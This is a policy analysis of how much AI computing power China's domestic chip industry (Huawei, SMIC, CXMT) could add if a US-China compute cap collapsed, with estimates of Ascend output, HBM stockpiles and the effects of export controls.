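# China's domestic AI chip production as a reserve if an international compute cap collapsed

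## Compute caps, breakout and the parts of an AI chip

Large AI models run on specialised chips, and training the most capable ones takes tens of thousands of chips working together. Governments could slow AI development by limiting those chips or what people do with them. Suppose the United States and China agreed to such a limit, one side later walked out, and China then wanted more AI chips than it had. It could not count on buying them abroad, because the US government already restricts what Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, may sell there. China would have to rely on its own industry, including its chip plants and their equipment, its memory makers, and any stockpiled parts. How much computing power could that industry add, and how soon?

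No international compute cap exists, as far as anyone has disclosed, and few authors have asked how much China's domestic chip production would matter if one collapsed. Most of the usable estimates come from the debate over American export controls, which focuses on how far China trails Nvidia. That comparison can mislead here. If the cap had also held down American production, Chinese output that looks trivial next to Nvidia's current sales might be large compared with everything else in a capped world.

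### What a cap could limit

A compute cap is an agreed limit on AI computing power. It could limit the chips each side owns, the chips each side makes (a production cap), or what the chips may do (a use cap). A use cap would most likely restrict the size of a training run, measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The three kinds are easy to combine. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above a set size, keep all but small groups of chips in monitored facilities, and track new chips as they leave the factory.

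The choice between a use cap and a production cap matters a good deal on 2 June. Under a pure use cap, the factories have kept running, so the party that leaves has a large stock of chips and working production lines. Under a production cap that held, it would have a smaller stock, and its plants would have to restart or convert from other work.

The term "breakout" comes from nuclear arms control, where a country's breakout time is the time between deciding to build a nuclear weapon and having enough fissile material for one. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran restricted both the country's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium, and aimed to keep breakout time at a year or more. Both restrictions were necessary because a stock of partly enriched uranium reduces the work the centrifuges still have to do. Similarly, a stock of half-made AI chips reduces the work needed to produce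 finished ones.

For AI chips, breakout means expanding rapidly and openly beyond the limits of an agreement after a party leaves it or it collapses. One weakness of the analogy with nuclear breakout is that no amount of computing power corresponds to "enough for one bomb". A single breakout time is therefore of little use unless somebody first names a target, such as a training run of a given size. It is more useful to estimate how much computing power would be added after three months, six months, a year and two years.

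Breakout also differs from cheating in that it is done openly. Even inspectors who found every hidden data centre could not stop a government from announcing that it was leaving. Scher and colleagues concede that the monitoring in their own design would catch covert violations but would not prevent overt ones, which they would answer with sanctions and, if necessary, harsher measures.

### Installed chips, stored parts and the capacity to make more

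Figures for "China's compute" often run together quantities that behave very differently after a cap ends.

Chips already installed in data centres are available at once, wherever they came from, and many came from abroad. According to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), a US House of Representatives committee disclosed that Washington had cleared close to 900,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD for export to Chinese firms between December 2025 and May 2026. Approval does not mean the chips were delivered, and US officials have since complained of thin demand. The chips that did arrive and went into service are part of the installed stock, but they do not show how many more China could add.

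Stored goods include finished chips that haven't been installed, and logic dies and memory that haven't yet been combined. They can be turned into working computers quickly, but only once. Production capacity, meaning plants, equipment and trained staff, takes longer to have an effect but keeps producing chips every month. If a warehouse holds parts for 300,000 chips and a plant can make 20,000 a month, the plant's total output will take fifteen months to match the warehouse's stock.

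A production reserve is the manufacturing capacity, parts and equipment that could add AI chips after a cap ends. Finished chips in storage are not strictly part of it, because they have already been made. An estimate should still count them, since they would be available first, but should leave out chips that are already installed.

Even in a normal year, production figures can reflect stockpiled parts as well as manufacturing capacity. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. Much of that output drew on foreign silicon and memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in during 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI models the stockpile as fully spent by the end of 2026. The 2026 total therefore overstates what Chinese plants can make unaided.

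### How an AI chip is made

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications group, designs the Ascend chips. SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation) is China's leading foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) is the country's largest memory maker. Huawei is a customer of both, but it also has a wider role in the supply chain. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies towards over 70 percent self-sufficiency across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028.

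An AI chip's logic die, a rectangle of silicon a few centimetres across, does the computing. A chip plant, or fab, builds many dies at once on a thin disc called a wafer. The fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a circuit pattern onto it, etches or deposits material, and repeats the cycle layer by layer. The industry measures a fab's size in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers the fab begins processing each month.

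China is at its greatest disadvantage in lithography, the projection step. The most advanced fabs use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), whose short wavelength prints fine lines. Chinese fabs have only the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. SMIC can still print fine features with them by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra pass takes machine time, adds cost and creates another chance of error. Its best processes are the 7nm-class nodes N+2 and N+3, though some analysts rate N+3 as 5nm-class. According to Epoch AI, N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the process that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC will use for Nvidia's Rubin chip.

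The plant then cuts the wafer into dies, some of which do not work. The share that work is the yield. Defects are spread roughly evenly over the wafer, so the chance that a die has none drops exponentially as the die gets larger. This probably explains why Huawei moved to smaller dies. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, but the 950 relies much more on SMIC, where large dies are riskier to make.

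A logic die needs data quickly, so leading AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of thin memory dies stacked and wired together vertically. CXMT came to HBM late and is still expanding its output. It already makes large quantities of LPDDR, a cheaper memory with lower bandwidth, and one version of the Ascend 950 appears to use a similar memory.

Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and HBM stacks, which sit side by side on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon that carries thousands of very fine wires between them. Nvidia's Blackwell chip puts two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks into one package. If the assembly fails, the good parts inside are wasted, so each added component makes a failure more expensive.

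The finished package goes onto a circuit board, the board into a server, and the server into a rack with power, cooling and network links. Huawei puts unusual effort into this last stage to make up for weaker chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks in one high-speed network, while Nvidia's comparable product connects 72.

Every chip needs all of these parts, so the scarcest one limits output. Suppose that in one month China makes enough logic dies for 100,000 chips and enough HBM for 40,000, and can package 70,000. It gets at most 40,000 chips, less whatever fails in assembly. The surplus dies go into storage and form a reserve that may be unplanned. In a breakout, those dies would be useless until matching memory became available, while stored HBM would be useful immediately. Epoch AI considers HBM the binding constraint on Huawei at present.

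### The H100-equivalent and what it leaves out

One chip may do several times the work of another, so chip counts alone are a poor measure of computing capacity. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the rated arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. The conversion normally uses total processing performance (TPP), a measure from the American export rules that multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. An Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion, which gives a TPP of 8,000, or about half an H100e.

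Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with a total computing power of 880,000 H100e. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips come to 23 million H100e, so Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, with less than 4 percent of the computing power.

H100e is a convenient but crude unit, most obviously because it leaves out memory. The two versions of the Ascend 950 have the same logic dies and therefore the same H100e rating, but one has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second and the other has 4, so they perform very differently when training models or generating long answers. Nvidia's H200 likewise counts as one H100e despite having much more memory than an H100. The unit also ignores networking, which determines how much time thousands of linked chips spend waiting for one another, and Huawei's large systems may be better in this respect than their rating suggests.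 However, Huawei's programming tools are much less mature than Nvidia's, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips probably deliver less in practice than their rating implies. An H100e figure for Chinese chips is best read as an upper limit on useful work, and chips with LPDDR may fall well short of it.

### Export controls from 2019 to 2026

China's current strengths and gaps owe much to the order in which Washington and its allies cut off supplies. The early measures targeted particular companies. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so suppliers of American technology needed a licence to deal with it. The Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld the licence that the equipment maker ASML needed to ship an EUV machine to China, and no Chinese fab has received such a machine since. In 2020 the United States extended its rules to chips that foreign fabs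 make with American equipment, which ended TSMC's open business with Huawei. The Commerce Department added SMIC to the Entity List that December.

On 7 October 2022 the controls widened from individual companies to the whole of China, covering advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. According to CSIS, the chip rule covered only chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 by blowing tiny fuses built in to switch off defective parts, left the processing power unchanged, and sold the result in China as the A800. It followed with the H800, a lightly re-engineered H100. American officials understood the problem by December 2022 but did not close the loophole until October 2023. Nvidia reported over $9 billion of sales to China in the intervening year, though not all of that was for AI.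 A compute cap written in H100e would give designers the same reason to build chips with capabilities that H100e doesn't measure.

Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on chipmaking equipment during 2023, after Chinese fabs had had time to stock up. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was the last major input to be restricted. The United States did not limit its sale to China until December 2024, when it also added more types of equipment to its controls, and Huawei stockpiled HBM in the meantime.

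The Trump administration then loosened policy on finished chips, clearing sales of the H200 to China in December 2025. Policy tightened again on 19 November 2026, when a new rule took effect requiring a licence for advanced chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, which is about 750 H100e. The rule also tightened the conditions under which foundries and packaging firms may handle advanced chips for designers whom Washington has not approved. That provision matters to Huawei's reserve because investigators who took apart an Ascend 910C found TSMC dies inside it.

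Each import restriction gives Chinese buyers another reason to turn to Huawei. President Trump made this point on 20 November: "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

### Where the talks stood in late 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. The May summit in Beijing included talk of guardrails, but nobody signed anything, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). The September summit in Washington produced two results, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The first was a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration's name for AI is "super intelligence", or SI), with its next meeting due by November. The second was a channel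 for the two governments to alert each other to serious AI incidents.

There has been little follow-up. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

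Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the meeting includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump announced that he and Xi would draw up "joint guardrails", without saying what these would cover or when negotiations would start. In Shenzhen he had also said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

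None of the measures that either government has described would limit how many chips a country owns or makes, or how large a model it trains. A cap would need numerical limits, declarations of fabs and data centres, and some way to check them, and the two governments have yet to explain how their incident channel would work. No public evidence suggests that "joint guardrails" will develop into something like a cap, though in principle they could. The chip dispute has got worse. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule, as The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and the trade truce between the two countries runs only to 10 January 2027. In early December, Trump and Xi were preparing to discuss the truce at their fourth meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami.

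## Three views of the size of China's reserve

The literature contains three views of the size of China's reserve, though most of it was written for other purposes. Analysts asking whether Huawei can catch up with Nvidia supply the case for a small reserve. The case for a large one comes from industry research, press reports of Beijing's expansion plans, and critics of American export controls. People who design AI treaties hold that the size depends on the treaty. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has published the best evidence for a large reserve, but unlike those critics, it wants export controls tightened because it thinks they work.

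### The case for a small reserve

Epoch AI has made the most detailed case that China's output is small and will stay small. Chris McGuire made the case more bluntly in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations after the Trump administration cleared the H200 for sale to China. He set out to refute part of the administration's reasoning, that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor anyway.

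A chipmaker's output of computing power is the number of chips it makes times the power of each chip. Huawei trails Nvidia on both, so although it makes a respectable number of chips, their total computing power is only a few percent of Nvidia's. Huawei's stated strategy is to make up for weak chips with large numbers of them. McGuire tested this by assuming twice the output that the highest public estimates allowed. Huawei's share still fell from year to year because Nvidia was increasing both the number and the power of its chips.

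Even that output overstates what Chinese industry can make by itself, since so much of it relied on foreign parts. McGuire notes that on Huawei's own roadmap, the Ascend 950 of 2026 has a lower rated performance than the 910C of 2025. Companies don't usually plan to replace a chip with a slower one, and McGuire suspects that SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips in quantity and that TSMC made most of the earlier dies, perhaps all of them. That may be so, but the roadmap is weak evidence on its own. The 950's smaller dies would lower its rating anyway, and Huawei might have chosen them for their yield even if SMIC was coping reasonably well.

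Epoch AI expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to hold Huawei back for the next year or so, and expects the weakness of its chips to start becoming the main constraint by 2028. Without EUV machines, SMIC can't print transistors much more densely than it does now, and its next process should add only about 20 percent. Huawei therefore has to get its gains from putting more silicon into each package. Later it hopes to stack logic dies on top of one another, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but it doesn't plan to do this in an Ascend chip before 2030. Nvidia is doing the same things with denser silicon, so Huawei's chips will still be much weaker than Nvidia's when China has plenty of memory.

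Huawei would also trail Nvidia under generous assumptions. Epoch AI estimated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese plants could supply, it would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI calls smuggling on that scale, worth over $40 billion, implausible. McGuire calculated that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's chip production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output, and concluded that Huawei's weakness shows the export controls are working.

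Epoch AI's analysis is hard to fault on whether Huawei can catch Nvidia, but it needs two adjustments to serve as an estimate of China's reserve. First, it counts only Huawei's output. It assumes that other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, will take a growing share of CXMT's HBM, leaving Huawei with 65 percent by 2028. That lowers Huawei's output but not China's, which could be about 50 percent larger than Huawei's if the other firms used the memory equally well. Second, the analysis assumes that Nvidia is unrestrained.

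### The case for a large one

No single author makes this whole case. It rests on a forecast in SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) that by the end of 2025 SMIC would have enough capacity that the supply of logic dies would no longer limit Ascend production.

Their reasoning matters more for a breakout than the date does. SMIC chooses to give only a small part of its advanced capacity to Ascend dies, because small phone processors yield better than large AI dies and are more profitable. A government that cared more about AI chips than about profit could change the allocation quickly. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. They add that China wouldn't run out of phones, because Oppo and Xiaomi have their processors made at TSMC. After a breakout,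 though, TSMC might turn those firms away, and they would then need capacity at SMIC too. Huawei is also building its own fabs, and Patel and colleagues cite reporting that these could together out-produce SMIC by 2026.

On this view, China can equip such plants because it bought the machines before export controls could stop it. When Washington tightens its equipment controls, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all, and Chinese firms use the gap to order years' worth of tools. The older ASML machines that China could still import in 2025 can make 7nm-class chips by repeated exposure if somebody covers the extra cost. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* points out that TSMC and Samsung both made 7nm chips this way before they moved to EUV. Rhodium argues that as long as SMIC's machines keep running, it could in theory make these chips in growing numbers and with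 fewer defects, while state money covered its losses.

This argument depends heavily on state support. A commercial foundry with SMIC's yields would hesitate to expand, but SMIC has Beijing's backing and customers who can't easily go elsewhere. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) counts a protected home market and vast production capacity as advantages that the United States can't match without allies, though it covers the whole AI industry, not only chips. According to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that China wanted the fivefold increase within one to two years and a far bigger addition by 2030. Central and local governments were pressing chipmakers to expand, and Hua Hong, a foundry that had kept to older processes, was joining in.

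These figures are targets from unnamed sources, and Nikkei cautioned that export controls might prevent China from getting the equipment. Nikkei's figure for China's present capacity is less than half of what SemiAnalysis estimated for SMIC alone. Because estimates of existing capacity differ by more than a factor of two, a target for 2030 deserves little weight.

The obvious weakness in this case is memory, but its supporters answer that China already has the wafers. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT's capacity for ordinary memory to rival that of Micron, its American competitor, in 2026. Less than half of CXMT's wafers would be enough for tens of millions of HBM stacks. CXMT lacked the tooling to convert its lines to HBM and the experience to get good yields. Patel and colleagues call the conversion "inevitable", though they think well-aimed sanctions could slow it massively.

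Critics of export controls also make a longer-run argument in American Affairs, that without the controls Chinese fabs would have stayed reluctant to rely on inferior domestic tools. This is plausible, because toolmakers learn most from customers who run their machines every day, and few fabs would choose domestic tools while they could buy the best foreign equipment. The controls have left them less choice. TrendForce describes how JHICC, a memory maker on the American blacklist, has become a place where Chinese firms test new equipment on a working production line.

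Chinese industry leaders also sound confident. CSIS takes Ren Zhengfei's remarks to Xi as a sign of renewed optimism about domestic chips, though what a founder tells his head of state is weak evidence about yields. CSIS itself thinks export controls can at best slow Huawei and SMIC.

Export controls may have both hurt China's chip industry and strengthened it, because they can cut its output this year and still leave it more independent in 2032. The later industry would matter more in a breakout, which could only happen after two governments had negotiated, signed and abandoned a cap.

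### The case that the agreement decides

A cap that lasted several years would change the chip industry before anyone broke out of it. Treaty designers start from this effect, which chip analysts have no reason to consider.

Scher and colleagues describe two extremes. If AI chips stay in place, a country that decided to break the agreement might do so quickly, leaving others little time to respond. If the parties decommissioned both the chips and their supply chain, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They chose to leave the chips in place because running existing models is valuable, and they rely on inspection and the political will to enforce the rules.

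The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group published as a recommendation in July 2026, is much more permissive. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China hold back progress in AI software while their stocks of chips keep growing in places that both can inspect. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique published by Forethought, describes what a collapse would then look like. It reads the plan as implying that the world's AI compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and about a hundredfold again by 2040, while China's holdings rise from a tenth of America's before the deal to more than half in 2040. If China walked out that year, it would keep the huge chip industry that the deal had allowed it to build.

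To address this, Plan A would put each side's data centres and fabs where the other side can destroy them if it detects a violation. Each country would also keep some compute in "cold storage", in proportion to what it had before the deal. China would drop back to a tenth of America's compute if both sides carried out the threat, but would keep more than half if neither did. Forethought doubts that either government would carry it out, because doing so would bring about the loss of most of its own physical economy.

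Forethought leans instead towards banning new AI chips and fabs at the start and letting capabilities grow slowly through better software. Governments could permit more fabs later, but they would find it very hard to tear down profitable ones. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed something similar, with heavy restrictions on compute supply, and guessed that this would gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Under such a plan, China's production reserve would be whatever remained of the industry that existed at signing. Its machines would be older, and its staff would have moved on to other work.

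How long the agreement lasts also matters, because under a permissive deal each extra year before a collapse adds to the reserve China could keep. Plan A's supporters don't assume that the agreement will last. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, cites the Iran nuclear deal, which by its count barely lasted two years, and urges the parties to get what they want within a decade or two.

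The terms also determine what inspectors can see. The Astral Codex Ten post calls control over new chips "easy" because only a few companies can design them and only a few factories, including SMIC's, can make them. Both governments would station auditors in those factories. That looks optimistic if, as SemiAnalysis reports, Huawei's fabs belong to a growing network of shell companies, because auditors at SMIC would learn nothing about a plant its owner had never declared.

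This line of argument gives a direction but not a quantity. Nobody can work out from a treaty's wording how many chips Chinese fabs could make in the first year after it failed. That estimate has to come from the chip analysts.

### How far the views fit together

These views are more compatible than the debate over export controls suggests. Patel and colleagues argue that logic dies are plentiful, but they also say in the same article that HBM is the bottleneck and that controls have worked. They think China could easily have made more Ascend chips in 2025 if it had had enough memory to go with the dies. Beijing seems to have agreed. In that year's trade talks, it asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines.

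China can therefore have both small output and large spare capacity in logic. Much of the remaining disagreement between the two camps comes from looking at different dates. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, at least thirteen times Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, which Epoch AI still considers far behind Nvidia. The treaty designers argue that such growth would depend on whether a cap allowed it.

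In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM. Epoch AI now estimates 1.5 million. Leftover and smuggled memory explains part of the difference, but half of the chips are a version of the Ascend 950 that uses no HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for the leading models, and they may still be right about that. Using slower memory lets Huawei make more chips despite the HBM bottleneck, but those chips do fewer kinds of work well.

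### Where they part

Six points remain in dispute.

1. Whether China can sustain its present output. With the foreign stockpile gone and only Chinese HBM to use, Huawei gets back to roughly its 2026 total in 2028, on Epoch AI's estimate. Anyone who expects a large reserve has to believe that CXMT will move faster than that, or that chips without HBM will do.

2. Which input binds. Almost everyone says HBM at present. But Huawei could stretch its memory by pairing more logic with each gigabyte, and SMIC's wafers might then become the limit. The answer determines which stored parts would be worth having on the day a cap ended.

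3. Whether Chinese fabs can keep foreign machines running. In early 2025, according to Rhodium Group, Japan and the Netherlands restricted spare parts and upgrades but still let their companies service machines already in China. The toolmakers said that if they left, Chinese engineers trained on the equipment would take over. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a panel of the US Congress, also found that gaps in the rules on servicing let Chinese fabs maintain restricted tools. The collapse of a cap would be an obvious moment for the allies to close those gaps, and the toolmakers' claim would then get a proper test.

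4. How much China could hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that the parties could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive, as Astral Codex Ten relates. Those estimates are for chips that already exist. An undeclared fab would be a worse problem, because it would go on making more.

5. What the cap leaves in place. The forecasts from Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis assume no cap at all, so they fit the end of a pure use cap much better than the end of a production cap.

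6. What to measure the reserve against. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* distinguishes the overall gap in compute between the two countries from the number of chips that a single frontier model requires. The choice can reverse the answer. Next to Nvidia's annual output, Huawei's looks minor. Next to the 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues suggest as the largest permitted training run, it is enormous: a thousand H100s, working at 40 percent of their rated 8-bit speed, would pass that limit in about two weeks.

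## What Huawei's current output is made from

Huawei's recent output relied heavily on logic dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. An estimate of what China could make by itself has to exclude the chips that depended on these imports, which requires tracing where the parts of each chip model came from.

### The Ascend range

Huawei's main AI chip in 2024 was the 910B, which has one logic die and 64 GB of memory. The 910C of 2025 has two such dies and twice the memory. In 2026 Huawei began to replace it with the 950, which comes in two versions. Huawei sells the 950PR mainly for reading a language model's prompts, during which the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches from memory. It sells the 950DT, which has much faster memory, for training and for writing answers. Writing answers benefits from faster memory because the chip has to read the model from memory again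 for each piece of the answer.

| Chip | Availability | Memory | Memory bandwidth | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 2025 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 0.79 |
| 950PR | early 2026 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 0.51 |
| 950DT | late 2026 | 96 or 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 0.51 |
| 960DT | planned for early 2027 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 1.01 |
| 960PR | planned for late 2027 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s | 1.01 |

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* gives the specifications of the 960s, and Epoch AI gives those of the older chips. The 910C can't do 8-bit arithmetic natively, so Epoch AI rates it by its 16-bit speed. The figure of 0.79 is the value needed to match Epoch AI's total for 2026.

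Nobody outside Huawei seems sure what kind of memory the 950PR uses. Huawei calls it HiBL 1.0 and describes it as its own kind of HBM. *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* also report it as HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The bandwidth, half that of the 910C, also fits Epoch AI's reading. If the memory were HBM, Huawei would have a far larger source of it than anyone has identified.

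The 960DT would be a poor choice for a country short of HBM. It has twice the computing power of the 96 GB 950DT but needs three times as much memory. In a breakout, Huawei could get more H100e per gigabyte by continuing to make the older chip.

### Output in 2024 and 2025

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs. In September 2025, they expected 805,000 for that year, including 653,000 910Cs. They reached these figures by comparing the dies that TSMC and SMIC had made with the HBM available to go with them. Epoch AI's 2025 figure is similar, at 800,000, but it isn't fully independent because several of its inputs come from SemiAnalysis.

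A US official put the ceiling for 2025 at about 200,000, a quarter of these estimates. Patel and colleagues dismissed that number as far too low, arguing that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with only a small percentage of its advanced capacity.

The two sides may have been counting different things. The 200,000 figure might have been defensible, if pessimistic, as an estimate of the chips China could make with its own dies, which would exclude everything built from Huawei's stock of foreign dies. But it is too low to be a ceiling on everything Huawei shipped. According to the market research firm IDC, as reported in 世界新聞網's *瑞銀：中國算力大爆發 國產AI晶片市占2028年上看88％*, Huawei shipped about 300,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2025 alone. Some of those may have been made in 2024, and IDC may count smaller chips too, but neither seems likely to explain a gap this large.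 About 800,000 is the better estimate of total output.

### Logic dies from TSMC

In 2024, Huawei got around American rules barring it from TSMC's fabs by buying roughly $500 million of 7nm wafers through Sophgo, according to Epoch AI, which describes Sophgo as a shell company. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies. If the two figures describe the same purchases, Huawei paid about $170 per die.

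That was enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs, before any losses in assembly. The Ascend chips that Patel and colleagues count for 2024 and 2025 required about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if one package in five failed. TSMC's dies could therefore have supplied every Ascend chip of both years. SMIC made some of the dies, so TSMC's stock lasted longer, and Patel and colleagues expected it to last until about June 2026.

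By then Huawei needed TSMC's dies less. Patel and colleagues calculated that with enough high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could have made 1,175,000 Ascend chips in 2025 from the dies available to it. The memory shortage therefore reduced its output by about 370,000 chips. Any dies already made for those chips would have gone into storage.

Other chips in Huawei's AI systems may also come from Taiwan. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC was still making Huawei's network switch chips in 2025, through shell companies, and had also made its data-centre processors, on a more advanced process than the Ascend's. Huawei's full Atlas 950 SuperPoD has 8,192 Ascend chips and one data-centre processor for every four of them. If TSMC stopped making such parts and SMIC had to take over, they would use wafers that could have gone to AI chips, and estimates that count only Ascend dies leave out those wafers.

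### Memory bought before the controls

The US government announced export controls on HBM on 2 December 2024, after months of press reports that they were coming, and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung had failed to win much business from Western makers of AI chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that it shipped 7 million stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline, and that China obtained 13 million stacks in total, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung.

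Most of these stacks hold 16 GB. A 910C has 128 GB of memory, so it needs eight of them, and 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips. Samsung's shipments in that one month would have been enough for 875,000 chips, more than Huawei shipped in all of 2025. A compute cap that limited finished chips from an announced date, but did not cover memory, would encourage the same stockpiling before the date arrived.

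The figure of 1.6 million is based on the assumption that Huawei got all the stacks and wasted none. Epoch AI assumes that it got 80 percent, or 10.4 million, and that one package in five failed. On those assumptions, production in late 2024 and 2025 used 7.6 million stacks. The 300,000 910Bs took four each, the 610,000 910Cs took eight each, and failed packages took the rest. That would have left Huawei with 2.8 million stacks at the start of 2026, enough for 280,000 more working 910Cs.

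Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025, a year earlier than Epoch AI did. This seems to be mostly because they count many more of the older 910B chips than Epoch AI deducts memory for. If every chip they list for 2024 and 2025 used stockpiled memory, and assembly losses were as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would have used 9.8 million of its 10.4 million stacks. By either estimate, the stock would already be gone when a cap signed in 2027 or later began.

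Huawei also could not use the old 16 GB stacks in the 950DT, which according to Epoch AI needs faster stacks of at least 24 GB. To use them up, Huawei had to keep making a chip it was trying to replace. A government that stored HBM for a breakout several years away would have the same problem and need to store matching logic dies or keep an old production line open.

### Smuggled memory

Some HBM kept reaching China after the controls took effect. Patel and colleagues accuse two companies, CoAsia and Faraday, of supplying China with non-working chips that had good HBM attached. They say this route closed after they exposed it, though others may be open.

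Epoch AI uses the two companies' monthly revenue filings to estimate how much HBM is smuggled. It treats revenue above a normal baseline as payment for smuggled HBM, divides it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, and assigns 80 percent of the result to Huawei. This method counts extra revenue as smuggling even when it has another cause. The assumed price matters just as much, because at $30 per gigabyte the same revenue would buy half the memory. The estimate also leaves out smugglers who don't publish accounts, so the true figure could be higher as well as lower. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative and asks readers to treat it as a scenario.

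The estimate of smuggled memory affects the 2026 total both directly and indirectly. Epoch AI assumes that smuggled memory goes into 80,000 950DTs in 2026. It also assumes that memory smuggled in 2025 went into that year's 910Cs, which left enough of the old memory stock for another 150,000 910Cs in 2026. Together, these 230,000 chips provide about 160,000 H100e, or 18 percent of the year's computing power.

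### The estimate for 2026, part by part

Epoch AI gets its figure of 1.5 million chips for 2026 by adding up how many chips each source of memory could support. The H100e figures in the table use the ratings given above.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e | Could China repeat it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 | Probably |
| 910C | Foreign HBM from the stock | 430,000 | 339,000 | No |
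| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 | Yes, if the HBM exists |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | No |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 | |

Chips with Chinese memory account for two-thirds of the units but only 57 percent of the computing power, because the 910C, which uses foreign memory, is the most powerful chip on the list. Without foreign memory, China might be able to sustain production of about 500,000 H100e a year, or 42,000 a month. Three-quarters of that computing power would come from 950PRs, whose slow memory limits their uses. If only chips with HBM count, the figure falls to about 121,000 H100e a year.

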